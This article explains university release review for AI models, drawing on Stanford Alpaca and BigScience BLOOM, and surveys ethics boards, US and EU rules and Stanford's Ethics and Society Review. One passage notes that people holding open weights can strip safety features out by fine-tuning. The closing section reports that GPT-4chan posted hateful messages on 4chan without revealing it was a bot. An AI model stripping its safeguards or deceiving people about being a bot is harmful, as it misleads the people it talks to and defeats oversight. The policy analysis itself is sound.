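# How universities review AI models before release: Stanford Alpaca, BigScience BLOOM and the checks around them

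## What a university group decides when it releases a model

Universities and open research collaborations publish AI models, as companies do, but they generally work without a red team, the group that large developers assign to make a model fail or cause harm before outsiders do. They rely on ethics boards, conference reviewers, licences and their own deliberation. Release review is any process that examines a model, or the plan to publish it, before the model is public. Stanford University researchers announced Alpaca in March 2023, and the BigScience collaboration published BLOOM in July 2022. Both are well-known models that went through this kind of review.

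Alpaca is a small language model that follows written instructions. Five doctoral students and three faculty members made it at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). They adapted it from LLaMA, a model that Meta had opened to approved researchers earlier in 2023. *Alpaca*, the announcement by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, gives the cost of adapting it as less than $600. The team published its training data and recipe and opened a web page where anyone could try the model. It closed the page on 21 March and released the model on 13 April, in a form that works only for people who already have LLaMA.

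BLOOM is far larger and writes in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that hosts AI models for download, launched BigScience, the collaboration that built it, in spring 2021, according to *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* from CNRS, the French national research centre. Hundreds of people contributed to the model, and French public bodies gave the computer time, which Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) valued at about €3 million. On 12 July 2022 the collaboration published the complete model under a licence written for it. The paper *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes public release as the goal of the whole project, so BigScience had decided to publish long before it had a model to examine.

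### Weights and demos

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A very large number of these adjustments on general text produces a base model. The version of LLaMA that the Stanford team used has seven billion weights, and BLOOM has 176 billion. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

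A base model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes that. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers, told The Stanford Daily that this step "modifies the model to prefer completions that follow instructions". The Alpaca team generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, and fine-tuning on them took three hours on eight processors. BigScience trained BLOOM from scratch, which took about three and a half months on 384 processors of the same type.

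Developers commonly let the public use a model in one of two ways. In a hosted demo, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor and filter traffic or switch the page off. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can undo this once copies exist, because each copy runs on its owner's machine without the developer's involvement. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They add that people who hold the weights can remove safety features by fine-tuning and pass the altered version on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release matter more.

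There are other options between the demo and the download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. An API, which lets other people's programs query a model on the developer's servers, lets researchers do more than a demo does, and the developer can still track users and cut them off. The developer loses that control if the weights leak. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began in 2022 with hosted access and planned to release the weights later, but according to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

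### What, to whom, when and how

In May 2022, two months before BLOOM came out, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* argued that developers should stop treating release as a yes-or-no choice and instead decide what to release, to whom, when and how. Percy Liang, its first author, wrote it with Bommasani and two other Stanford scholars. He later co-wrote the Alpaca announcement, so at least one member of the Alpaca team knew the framework well.

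One framework divides what a group can release into direct and indirect assets. Direct assets give access to an existing model. Releasing the weights gives the most access, an API gives less, and having the developer run tests on a researcher's behalf gives less still. Indirect assets help people build a model: a paper describing it, the training code, the data, and computing power. A developer can also combine kinds of access, for example by letting researchers study the weights in depth inside an environment it controls, without giving them a copy.

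The options for "to whom" range from colleagues the developer trusts, to researchers who apply and are approved, to the general public. On timing, Liang and colleagues wanted developers to widen access in stages, each starting only after a condition is met, such as the model passing a safety standard or a set period for analysis ending. They also considered outside circumstances, above all what other models exist. Existing models affect a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. "How" covers the period after release, when developers should maintain the model, accept reports of failures and tell users when something changes. The four scholars also proposed a community review board to advise on such decisions.

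Sorted by this scheme, the two projects released the following.

| Asset | Kind | Who could get it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca web demo | Direct, nearest to API access | Anyone who accepted the terms | Yes, and the team did |
| Alpaca weights, as a difference file | Direct | Anyone could download it; only holders of LLaMA could use it | No |
| Alpaca training examples and code | Indirect | General public | No |
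| Alpaca announcement | Indirect | General public | No |
| BLOOM weights, final and intermediate | Direct | Anyone who accepted the licence | No |
| BLOOM API | Direct | General public | Yes |
| BLOOM training code | Indirect | General public, under an open-source licence | No |
| BLOOM training text | Indirect | 223 of 498 parts public; researchers could apply to help analyse the whole | Only the parts not yet public |
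| BLOOM paper, training log and model card | Indirect | General public | No |

The Alpaca difference file in the table records how far each of Alpaca's weights departs from the matching weight in LLaMA. The team's download page, Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, explains how to combine the file with Meta's weights to recover the full model. The upload date of 13 April comes from the change history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). Meta granted access to LLaMA case by case, so Meta, not Stanford, decided who could properly use Alpaca's weights. The list of Alpaca's data and code follows the copy of the project's description kept by Ecosyste.ms. A model card, in the last row, is a document that describes a model's training, intended uses, test results and limits.

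The Alpaca demo fits the scheme badly because Liang and colleagues defined release as access for researchers and set aside public testing and consumer products. Taori and colleagues said their demo was meant to help the research community, but anyone could use it. They also used it to collect reports of failures by asking users to flag bad answers on the page.

A model can be classed as fully open even when much of its training text is unavailable. Solaiman puts BLOOM in that category, defined as models whose every component can be downloaded, but BigScience could share fewer than half the parts of its training text because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners. The Alpaca team could share less. It published its own 52,000 examples, but according to the European Open Source AI Index, Meta never disclosed the text used to train LLaMA, the model Alpaca was built on. A group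 that adapts another developer's base model cannot inspect or release anything that developer has withheld.

How much the split between direct and indirect assets matters depends on how hard it is to produce one from the other. Liang and colleagues thought that a sufficiently detailed paper could stand in for the model, but mainly for people with large resources. That holds for BLOOM, whose training took more than a million hours of processor time, but not for Alpaca. Generating the examples cost the team less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100, so once the examples were public, anyone who already had LLaMA could produce a similar model for about the price of the fine-tuning. In late March 2023 a Stanford graduate, Eric J. Wang, published his own version, Alpaca-LoRA, and The Stanford Daily found a live demo of it on 2 April, after Stanford had closed the original. Hashimoto told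 the Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA. If so, Meta's release of LLaMA did more to determine what the public could do than any choice the Stanford team made afterwards.

The two groups also differed on timing. The Alpaca team first gave the public access that it could revoke, then gave a narrower group irrevocable access a month later. BigScience released the weights all at once to everyone who accepted the licence. By Hugging Face's dates, the final training run ended on 6 July and the release came on 12 July. That left six days to examine the finished model before release, though members could study earlier versions during training.

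### What a red team would add

A red team begins with a harm it wants to rule out, such as help with a biological weapon, and then tries to get that help from the model. If the model is hosted, the team writes prompts meant to get past the safeguards. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testing with prompts is not enough, because an attacker can retrain the model. Tse and colleagues point out that red teams working with open weights can use the same public tools as an attacker, which makes the test more realistic than prompting a model without access to its weights.

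OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published in August 2025, is an example of what companies do before an open release. OpenAI assessed how well the model resisted tampering, and its tests included questions on the practical, unwritten knowledge that biological work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on that knowledge and on troubleshooting, and open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. The first comparison is a concern because it puts the model close to the most capable system the company had. The second bears on marginal risk, because people could already download models of similar ability. A developer needs both comparisons to judge a release, and a university group without staff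 for such tests has neither. Taori and colleagues listed automatic red teaming as something they would like to do later.

### Where someone can check a university model

Even without a red team, a university model passes several points at which someone may examine it. In their usual order they are:

1. The funding or compute grant. A funder reads a plan for a model that does not yet exist. Stanford has added a step here, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which examines funding proposals for risks to society.
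2. The ethics board. At a US institution this is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves research on human subjects.
3. The team's own decision. The people who built the model weigh whether to publish it and which parts. BigScience had an ethical charter to guide it, a written statement of the values that its members agreed to follow.
4. Testing. The team, or outsiders whom it invites, measure what the model can do and how it fails.
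5. The licence. The team sets the terms of use. BigScience chose a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which permits use of a model except for listed purposes, and Le Scao and colleagues count 13 restrictions in it.
6. Publication. Someone uploads the files, usually with a model card. For the weights this is the last point at which a refusal still has its full effect.
7. Conference review. Reviewers judge a paper about the model, and some conferences, among them NeurIPS, a leading one in machine learning, add an ethics review.

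Some groups depart from this order. BigScience developed its licence while the project was still under way. The Stanford researchers skipped the last step by announcing Alpaca in a blog post, which did not need a conference's approval. A check may also come from outside the university. The Stanford team asked Meta for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights, because the model was derived from one of Meta's.

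These checks differ in what they examine, when they act, and whether they can stop the release. Refusing a compute grant can stop one. BigScience could not have trained BLOOM without a supercomputer, so a refusal in 2021 would probably have ended the project. But the people awarding the grant had only a proposal to judge, and they could not learn from it how the finished model would behave. Conference reviewers can read test results from a real model, but they decide only whether to accept the paper, and the authors may have published the weights months before.

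The third question needs care because advice can be mistaken for a veto. Liang and three colleagues proposed a board whose reviewers would recommend that a developer approve, reject or defer a researcher's request for access. The developer would still make the final decision, but the wider community would see any departure from the advice. They expected this pressure to change a developer's mind sometimes. It works only if the advice arrives while the developer still has the only copy of the weights.

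## Review that law and research rules require of universities

The institutional review board (IRB) at a US university is one of the few checks on a university model with the legal power to forbid the work. Its authority comes from the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The board may approve a study, require changes to it or reject it. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has rejected. The board can also suspend a study that departs from the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm to subjects.

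Each institutional review board has at least five members, including one who works mainly outside science and one who has no other connection with the institution. A board may invite specialists, such as someone who understands language models, to advise it, though they cannot vote. However, the Common Rule seldom requires a group to submit its plan to publish a model for board review.

### When research has human subjects

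The Common Rule covers a project if it is research, it involves human subjects, and a federal agency that has adopted the rule conducts, supports or otherwise regulates it. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Academic work on language models easily qualifies, because the definition includes development, testing and evaluation. Whether a federal agency is involved depends mostly on who funds the project. Model projects usually fail the human subjects condition.

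Section 46.102 defines a human subject as a living individual whose information or biological samples an investigator obtains through intervention or interaction with the person and then studies. A living individual is also a human subject if an investigator obtains, uses, analyses or generates private information that is traceable to them. Communicating with someone counts as interaction. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect that nobody would publish it, as with a medical record.

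Writing text that is used to train a language model does not make someone a human subject. An article on a public website is not private information, even if it names its author. Section 46.104 exempts research that reuses private information about identifiable people if that information has become publicly available. A group can therefore train a model on a large part of the public web without asking an IRB.

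Federal agencies must re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, and must assess whether new techniques can generate identifiable private information. A model that reproduces personal details from its training text is an obvious candidate. If agencies add such models to their list of these techniques, more training projects might come before a board.

### Why a board does not weigh harm to the public

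Suppose a group recruits 200 people to talk to a new model and plans to publish the weights afterwards. Because this study has human subjects, the board must decide, unless an exemption applies, whether the group has minimised the risks to participants and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. It might ask what happens if the model insults a volunteer, or who can read the transcripts. Under section 46.111(a)(2), however, it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation's example is an effect on public policy.

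The board's test concerns risks to research subjects. If a stranger uses the published model to defraud someone, the victim was never in the study, so Stanford's ESR, a separate process, handles that kind of harm. One could argue that the clause on long-range effects does not quite fit a model release, because weights are a working tool as well as a piece of knowledge, and someone could misuse them within a day. Even if the clause didn't apply, the board's test would still be limited to risks to subjects.

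The regulation also covers people other than the subjects, because it requires boards to have written procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". If the model gave out working instructions for a weapon in one of the 200 conversations, the researchers might have to report it. The report would alert the university, but it would not give the board a general power over the release.

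The review is also poorly timed for checking a model before release. A board approves a study before it begins, when the research group may not know how the finished model will behave. The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, but those reviews end once only data analysis remains, unless the board decides otherwise. A group that publishes its model's weights after testing may well publish them at that stage.

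### A fine-tuned model, step by step

The first three rows of the table cover a basic project, in which a university group with federal funding downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on text that another model wrote, and publishes the weights. Alpaca did nearly the same, though its base model was not fully public. The other rows cover steps that a group might add.

| Step | Does it involve human subjects? | Consequence under the Common Rule |
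|---|---|---|
| Download the base model and generate training examples with another model | No | No review |
| Fine-tune the model and run automatic tests | No | No review |
| Publish the weights | No | No review |
| Survey users about their experience of the model | Yes | Exempt if the group records the answers anonymously; if it keeps names, exemption may depend on a limited review of privacy |
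| Have volunteers solve puzzles with the model's help | Yes | Usually exempt if they agree beforehand, the task is brief and harmless, and the group protects their identities |
| Mislead volunteers about the purpose of such a test | Yes | Review, unless they agree beforehand to being misled |
| Fine-tune the model on private messages from identifiable patients | Yes | Review, unless an exemption for existing records applies |

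An IRB has its strongest grounds for stopping a release in the case in the last row. Before approving a study, the board must find adequate protection, where appropriate, for subjects' privacy and the confidentiality of their data. A model fine-tuned on patients' messages may later repeat parts of them, so the board could refuse to approve a plan to publish the weights because doing so could disclose the data. The refusal would protect the patients, but the board would not review a model with the same capacity for misuse if the group had trained it on machine-generated messages instead.

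A hosted demo is harder to classify. The developers may keep the questions visitors type. If they study what people ask a chatbot, or how people react to its answers, they are gathering information about living individuals through interaction. If they collect wrong answers to correct the model, the information is mainly about the model. One demo can serve both purposes, and the developers' written plan would largely determine whether a review board looked at it.

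### A European funder's rule

Applicants for European research funding have to address consequences that a US ethics board does not consider. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires applicants to submit an ethics self-assessment under Article 19 of its founding regulation. The self-assessment covers the foreseeable issues in a project's objective, conduct and likely impact. The European Commission screens the proposals and sends those with serious or complex issues for a fuller assessment. It must reject or end a project that proves ethically unacceptable.

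"Likely impact" is broad enough to include misuse of a published model. The Commission can also reject projects, but it does so mainly at the proposal stage, and only for projects that the programme funds. A group with national or private money does not go through this assessment, whatever it intends to publish.

### Models that could help design a pathogen

US policy on dual-use biological research, which could be used for harm as well as good, does consider harm to the public. A 2024 federal policy required oversight of two categories of laboratory work and included voluntary guidance on computational models, which were in neither category. The guidance encouraged universities to oversee any research, whoever funded it, that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an especially dangerous pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. A university that followed the guidance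 would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and data responsibly. This came close to a release review for biological models.

Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 called for a new policy and suspended federally funded research that might make biological agents more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) described US oversight at the time as a mix of law, guidance and self-governance that generally did not cover privately funded work. The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the federal agency that prepares for public health emergencies.

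The United States Government's new policy (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research meets this definition if it involves a biological agent, could seriously harm society, and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent panel reviews any proposal that might meet the definition and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.

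The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it develops models or uses them to design new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", which covers listed foreign countries, institutions and individuals. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent based on the computational work. So a university biologist with federal funding might need the panel's review before making an agent that a model had designed, while the group that built the model could publish its weights without that review. The policy would not cover someone who downloaded those weights and worked abroad with private money.

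Universities with federal life sciences funding must still check all their life sciences research, which under the policy includes bioinformatics, against the definitions. But the definitions require research "with a biological agent", so the check is unlikely to catch a project that only builds a model. The new policy has no equivalent of the 2024 guidance on overseeing models. Instead, the White House science office will convene officials to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

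Much of the system is unfinished. On 28 July 2026, NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, issued a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that describes its work on carrying out the policy as under way. Funding agencies have until 17 November 2026 to give institutions guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The suspension of May 2025 stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place. After that, an institution that breaks the policy could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These dates matter to groups that train models on genetic or protein data, but have little bearing on groups releasing general language models such as Alpaca and BLOOM.

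### California and New York

Two US states now regulate the developers of the largest models. California's law, SB 53, took its final form in September 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

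A developer that meets only the computing threshold must still publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage such risks, but the Assembly's analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

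SB 53 has no exemption for universities. A large university could far exceed the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, if the law counts tuition, grants and hospital income as revenue. In practice universities are outside the law because they do not train models with 10^26 operations. That computing threshold may change, since California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. Orrick, another law firm, writes in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the review is meant to keep the law focused on well-resourced companies as computing becomes cheaper and more models pass the threshold.

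New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the earlier text and replaces it with a new article. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

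Unlike California, New York exempts some universities. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (Public.Law, 2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state", to the extent that they are engaging in academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. As worded, the exemption would help Columbia University but not Stanford. The act applies to models that are developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a sufficiently large model from a Californian university could fall under it. Because the exemption applies only "to the extent" that a university is engaging in academic research, it would cover training and testing a model but may not cover offering it to the general public.

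The method of counting operations could eventually matter more to universities than the exemption does. The total includes both the original training run and later modifications to an earlier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A university that fine-tuned a very large public model might therefore pass 10^26 operations almost entirely because of another developer's computing.

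Alpaca's makers trained it on the output of a stronger model. The original RAISE Act also applied to "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The final version leaves them out of its definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A small university model therefore does not become a frontier model in New York merely because it was trained on a frontier model's output.

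### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets much lower thresholds, so its research exemptions matter more. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. It also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

A group that publishes its weights for everyone will have trouble relying on either exemption. The first ends when the model is placed on the market, and the act's preamble lists direct download as one way of doing that. The second can continue after publication, but only while research remains the model's sole purpose. Terms that limit the model to research help show that this is its purpose, while a licence that also lets businesses build products on it weakens the case. A university could also argue that its release is not supply to the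 market, because the act defines such supply as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free upload by a public university may not be commercial, though this would be harder to argue if a company was involved in the project.

If the act does apply, the provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
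- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and some university groups now publish compliance documents with their models. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model, but others may already have copies of the weights.

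The act does not set a minimum size for a general-purpose model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested a threshold of 10^23 training operations for models that generate language. It also advised that someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

### Alpaca and BLOOM under the rules of late 2026

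A common way to estimate the number of operations used to train a model is to multiply its number of weights by the number of text fragments it processes, and then by six. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and processed about 366 billion fragments, which gives roughly 4 × 10^23 operations. The version of LLaMA behind Alpaca has seven billion weights and processed about a trillion fragments, which gives roughly 4 × 10^22 operations. Alpaca's fine-tuning added less than a thousandth of that.

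The table applies the rules to a university that released a similar model today, trained without private data or biological experiments.

| Rule | Model of Alpaca's size | Model of BLOOM's size |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Does not cover the release | Does not cover the release |
| US policy on high-risk biology | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| California's SB 53 | Does not apply: about 2,500 times below the threshold | Does not apply: about 250 times below the threshold |
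| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Does not apply, for the same reason | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Probably do not apply: below the Commission's suggested size | Probably apply if the release counts as placing the model on the EU market |

Only the EU duties might apply, and only to the university with the larger model. The model's licence would determine how many of the four duties applied. Under a standard open-source licence, the university would need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, so a regulator might decide that it is not free and open-source and require the other two duties as well. The university could meet all four without anyone outside the project testing the model or approving its release.

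## Voluntary review of harm to society

US law lets a university publish most models without considering how they might harm the public. Since 2020, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has required some of the university's researchers to consider such harm. In *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview on the website of the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traced the idea to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about a rejected grant application. She had remarked that institutional review boards look at risks to human subjects rather than to society. Bernstein and Satz now chair the ESR with the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus.

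No law requires the ESR, but researchers must complete it to get money from a funder that has adopted it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they attached the review to grants because checklists and drop-in advice reach only the researchers who already care about ethics, and conferences ask about ethics after the research is finished. Most AI research at Stanford never goes before an institutional review board, but nearly all researchers need funding. The group therefore persuaded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which runs grant competitions, to withhold funding until applicants had completed the review.

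### How the ESR works

The process has five steps:

1. Applicants add a statement of about a page to their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. For each risk they give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and explain how their own design applies that principle.
2. HAI judges the proposals on academic merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
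3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5, which the applicants do not see, and write comments. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most.
4. All applicants receive the comments. The panel clears some projects immediately and asks other applicants to respond, which they do in writing, often with a promise to change something. This takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford CASBS's *Ethics & Society Review*, the web page of the centre that administers the process.
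5. The panel recommends to HAI whether to fund the project, and HAI decides.

*Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, Stanford's instructions for applicants, asks them to imagine their work after it has left the lab and others have commercialised it. It describes the ESR as "a coach, not a reviewer" and says that HAI's leadership settles any case on which the panel and the applicants cannot agree. Applicants must plan for each risk because researchers writing early statements tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

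Bernstein and colleagues describe three of the projects that the panel read in its first year.

| Project | Main concerns | What the researchers promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors for schools | Schools might use them to replace teachers; the system might neglect pupils likely to drop out | To design for a classroom with a teacher present, test with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity | Cleared after a written reply |
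| Models for interpreting remote-sensing data | Authoritarian states might use them for mass surveillance | To work only on sustainability and test the models worldwide | Cleared without a reply |
| Stress sensors for workplaces | Employers or governments might use them to monitor people | To explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper | Cleared after a meeting and further replies |

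The remote-sensing project raised the question most similar to the one a model release raises. The researchers argued that the project added little risk because the states in question could already collect enough data to train such models. The panelists replied that this assumed malicious users would find other data more attractive, but they did not insist on an answer. The panelists could not test the argument because the researchers had not yet built a model to compare with existing ones.

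### The first year's results

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, three of them more than once. It eventually recommended all 41 for funding.

In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists pointed out risks that the applicants had not mentioned, but they suggested ways to reduce a risk in only six. One medical researcher complained that the comments did not help in deciding how important each concern was.

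The evaluation team surveyed the seed-grant researchers and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All the respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and society review*, the version of the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, so the true share could be well under half. In follow-up interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change they had made. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question. Another researcher already had the data and so could not act on the panel's comments about data collection.

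These answers are researchers' opinions of the process and don't show whether it reduced harm. Bernstein and colleagues also did not measure the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few participants said they had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR. The more specific interview answers are better evidence than the 58% figure, but they come from very few people.

### Growth since 2021

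By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, totalling over $67 million in funding. The ESR's own organisers reported these figures in a submission to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse had come up in 61% of HAI projects, compared with at most 18 of the 35 seed projects, or about half, in the first year. The organisers noted that such misuse is often hard to prevent once a technology has left the lab.

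In one project in the submission, researchers wanted to build a tool that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel asked for stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR, which began to write a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers could monitor the tool's use as promised only if they did not publish its weights.

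The process has spread slowly outside HAI. *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), an overview from Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, reports that other Stanford programmes were exploring the ESR, that several large technology companies were using it as a model and that the European Commission's ethics service was learning about it. The overview names no other university that had adopted the ESR. The Stanford Daily found that researchers had also begun asking the panel for advice on projects outside the formal grant process.

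Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals is very different from reviewing 40. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff could sort the proposals first, so that faculty would review only about half. The EU has done ethics review on a far larger scale, screening 14,725 proposals for its Marie Skłodowska-Curie research grants between 2014 and 2020, according to *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals*. It uses outside experts, so a university that copied it would need a budget for reviewers.

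A national funder could apply this kind of review to far more research than one university can. Daily Nous' *Legislation Makes Ethical and Societal Issues Part of NSF Award Process* reported that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs the NSF to engage with the ethical and societal considerations of the research it funds. The ESR's organisers advised the NSF to ask applicants about possible harms alongside the benefits they already describe, and to add one or two reviewers to its existing panels rather than create a separate process.

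Reviews this broad seem to be uncommon elsewhere. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, observes that machine learning projects are rarely reviewed for their wider effects on society. Gold (2026) writes in *Pushing the Limits* that university ethics policies often define environmental harm so poorly that projects that need a lot of computing go unreviewed.

### What a review of proposals can miss

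The ESR reviews projects early, when researchers can still change their plans, but this means its panelists, like the people who award compute grants, judge a model that does not yet exist. The panel could ask the team to promise to test the model before publishing it, but it would have to recommend funding before seeing the results. After the first year, the organisers were arranging for researchers to report changes in their annual updates to HAI. These updates may come long after a model is finished, because fine-tuning can take only a few hours, as Alpaca's did.

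The ESR's power also depends on how much a project needs the grant money. A similar panel could have held up BLOOM, which depended on public computer time, but many research groups could find the few hundred dollars that Alpaca cost without applying for a new grant. Researchers can also avoid the ESR by finding another funder, as Bernstein and colleagues point out in response to the charge that it threatens academic freedom.

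### A review board for access to models

The board that Liang and three Stanford colleagues proposed in May 2022 would have acted later, when a developer already had a model. Liang and colleagues took the ESR as one of their examples. They thought it was a problem for each developer to set its release policy alone, because a single unsafe release could harm everyone, and because developers would keep rediscovering the same harms if they did not share what they had learned. Their board would work as follows:

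1. A developer announces which models are available and what research on them it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages that explains the goals, the kind of access needed and how the researcher will manage ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal. They may question the researcher and negotiate a different kind of access.
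4. The board gives its advice, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access agreed.

The board would include people from universities, companies and civil society. Liang and colleagues thought the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, while a board without any developers might be unrealistic and achieve little. They expected norms to develop from a series of decisions, each about a particular researcher, model and kind of access, and did not want the members to agree on general rules first.

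The proposal covered only researchers' access, so a public demo like the one Liang helped launch for Alpaca ten months later was outside the board's remit. The scheme also fits fully open releases badly, because the board acts when a researcher asks for access, and nobody needs to ask for a model that anyone can download. The board's five steps don't include deciding whether to open a model to the public, which was the most important decision for BLOOM.

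### The letter against GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Liang and Rob Reich, a political scientist who had co-written the board proposal, organised an open letter condemning the use of GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and the chief technology officer of DeepJudge, had made the model by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-source language model, on more than three years of posts from a section of the website 4chan notorious for racist and hateful content. He then had it post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan without revealing that a bot had written them.

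Kilcher also made the model available on Hugging Face. Vee points out in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download it and generate more of the same language. Fortune (2022) reported that people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face cut off access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that the company would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked.

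By 5 July, 360 people from universities and from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the letter. One was Tatsunori Hashimoto, who later helped make Alpaca. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as to detect it, but they objected to the deployment. *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, in AI Business, quotes their view that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure".

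Kilcher objected that nobody had shown him a concrete instance of harm, although he had asked one critic twice. This is a reasonable point about the downloads, since the letter identified no one whom a downloader had hurt. It is a weaker defence of the posts, because Kilcher had deceived the people who read and answered them, which is an objection to the experiment even if none of them suffered later.

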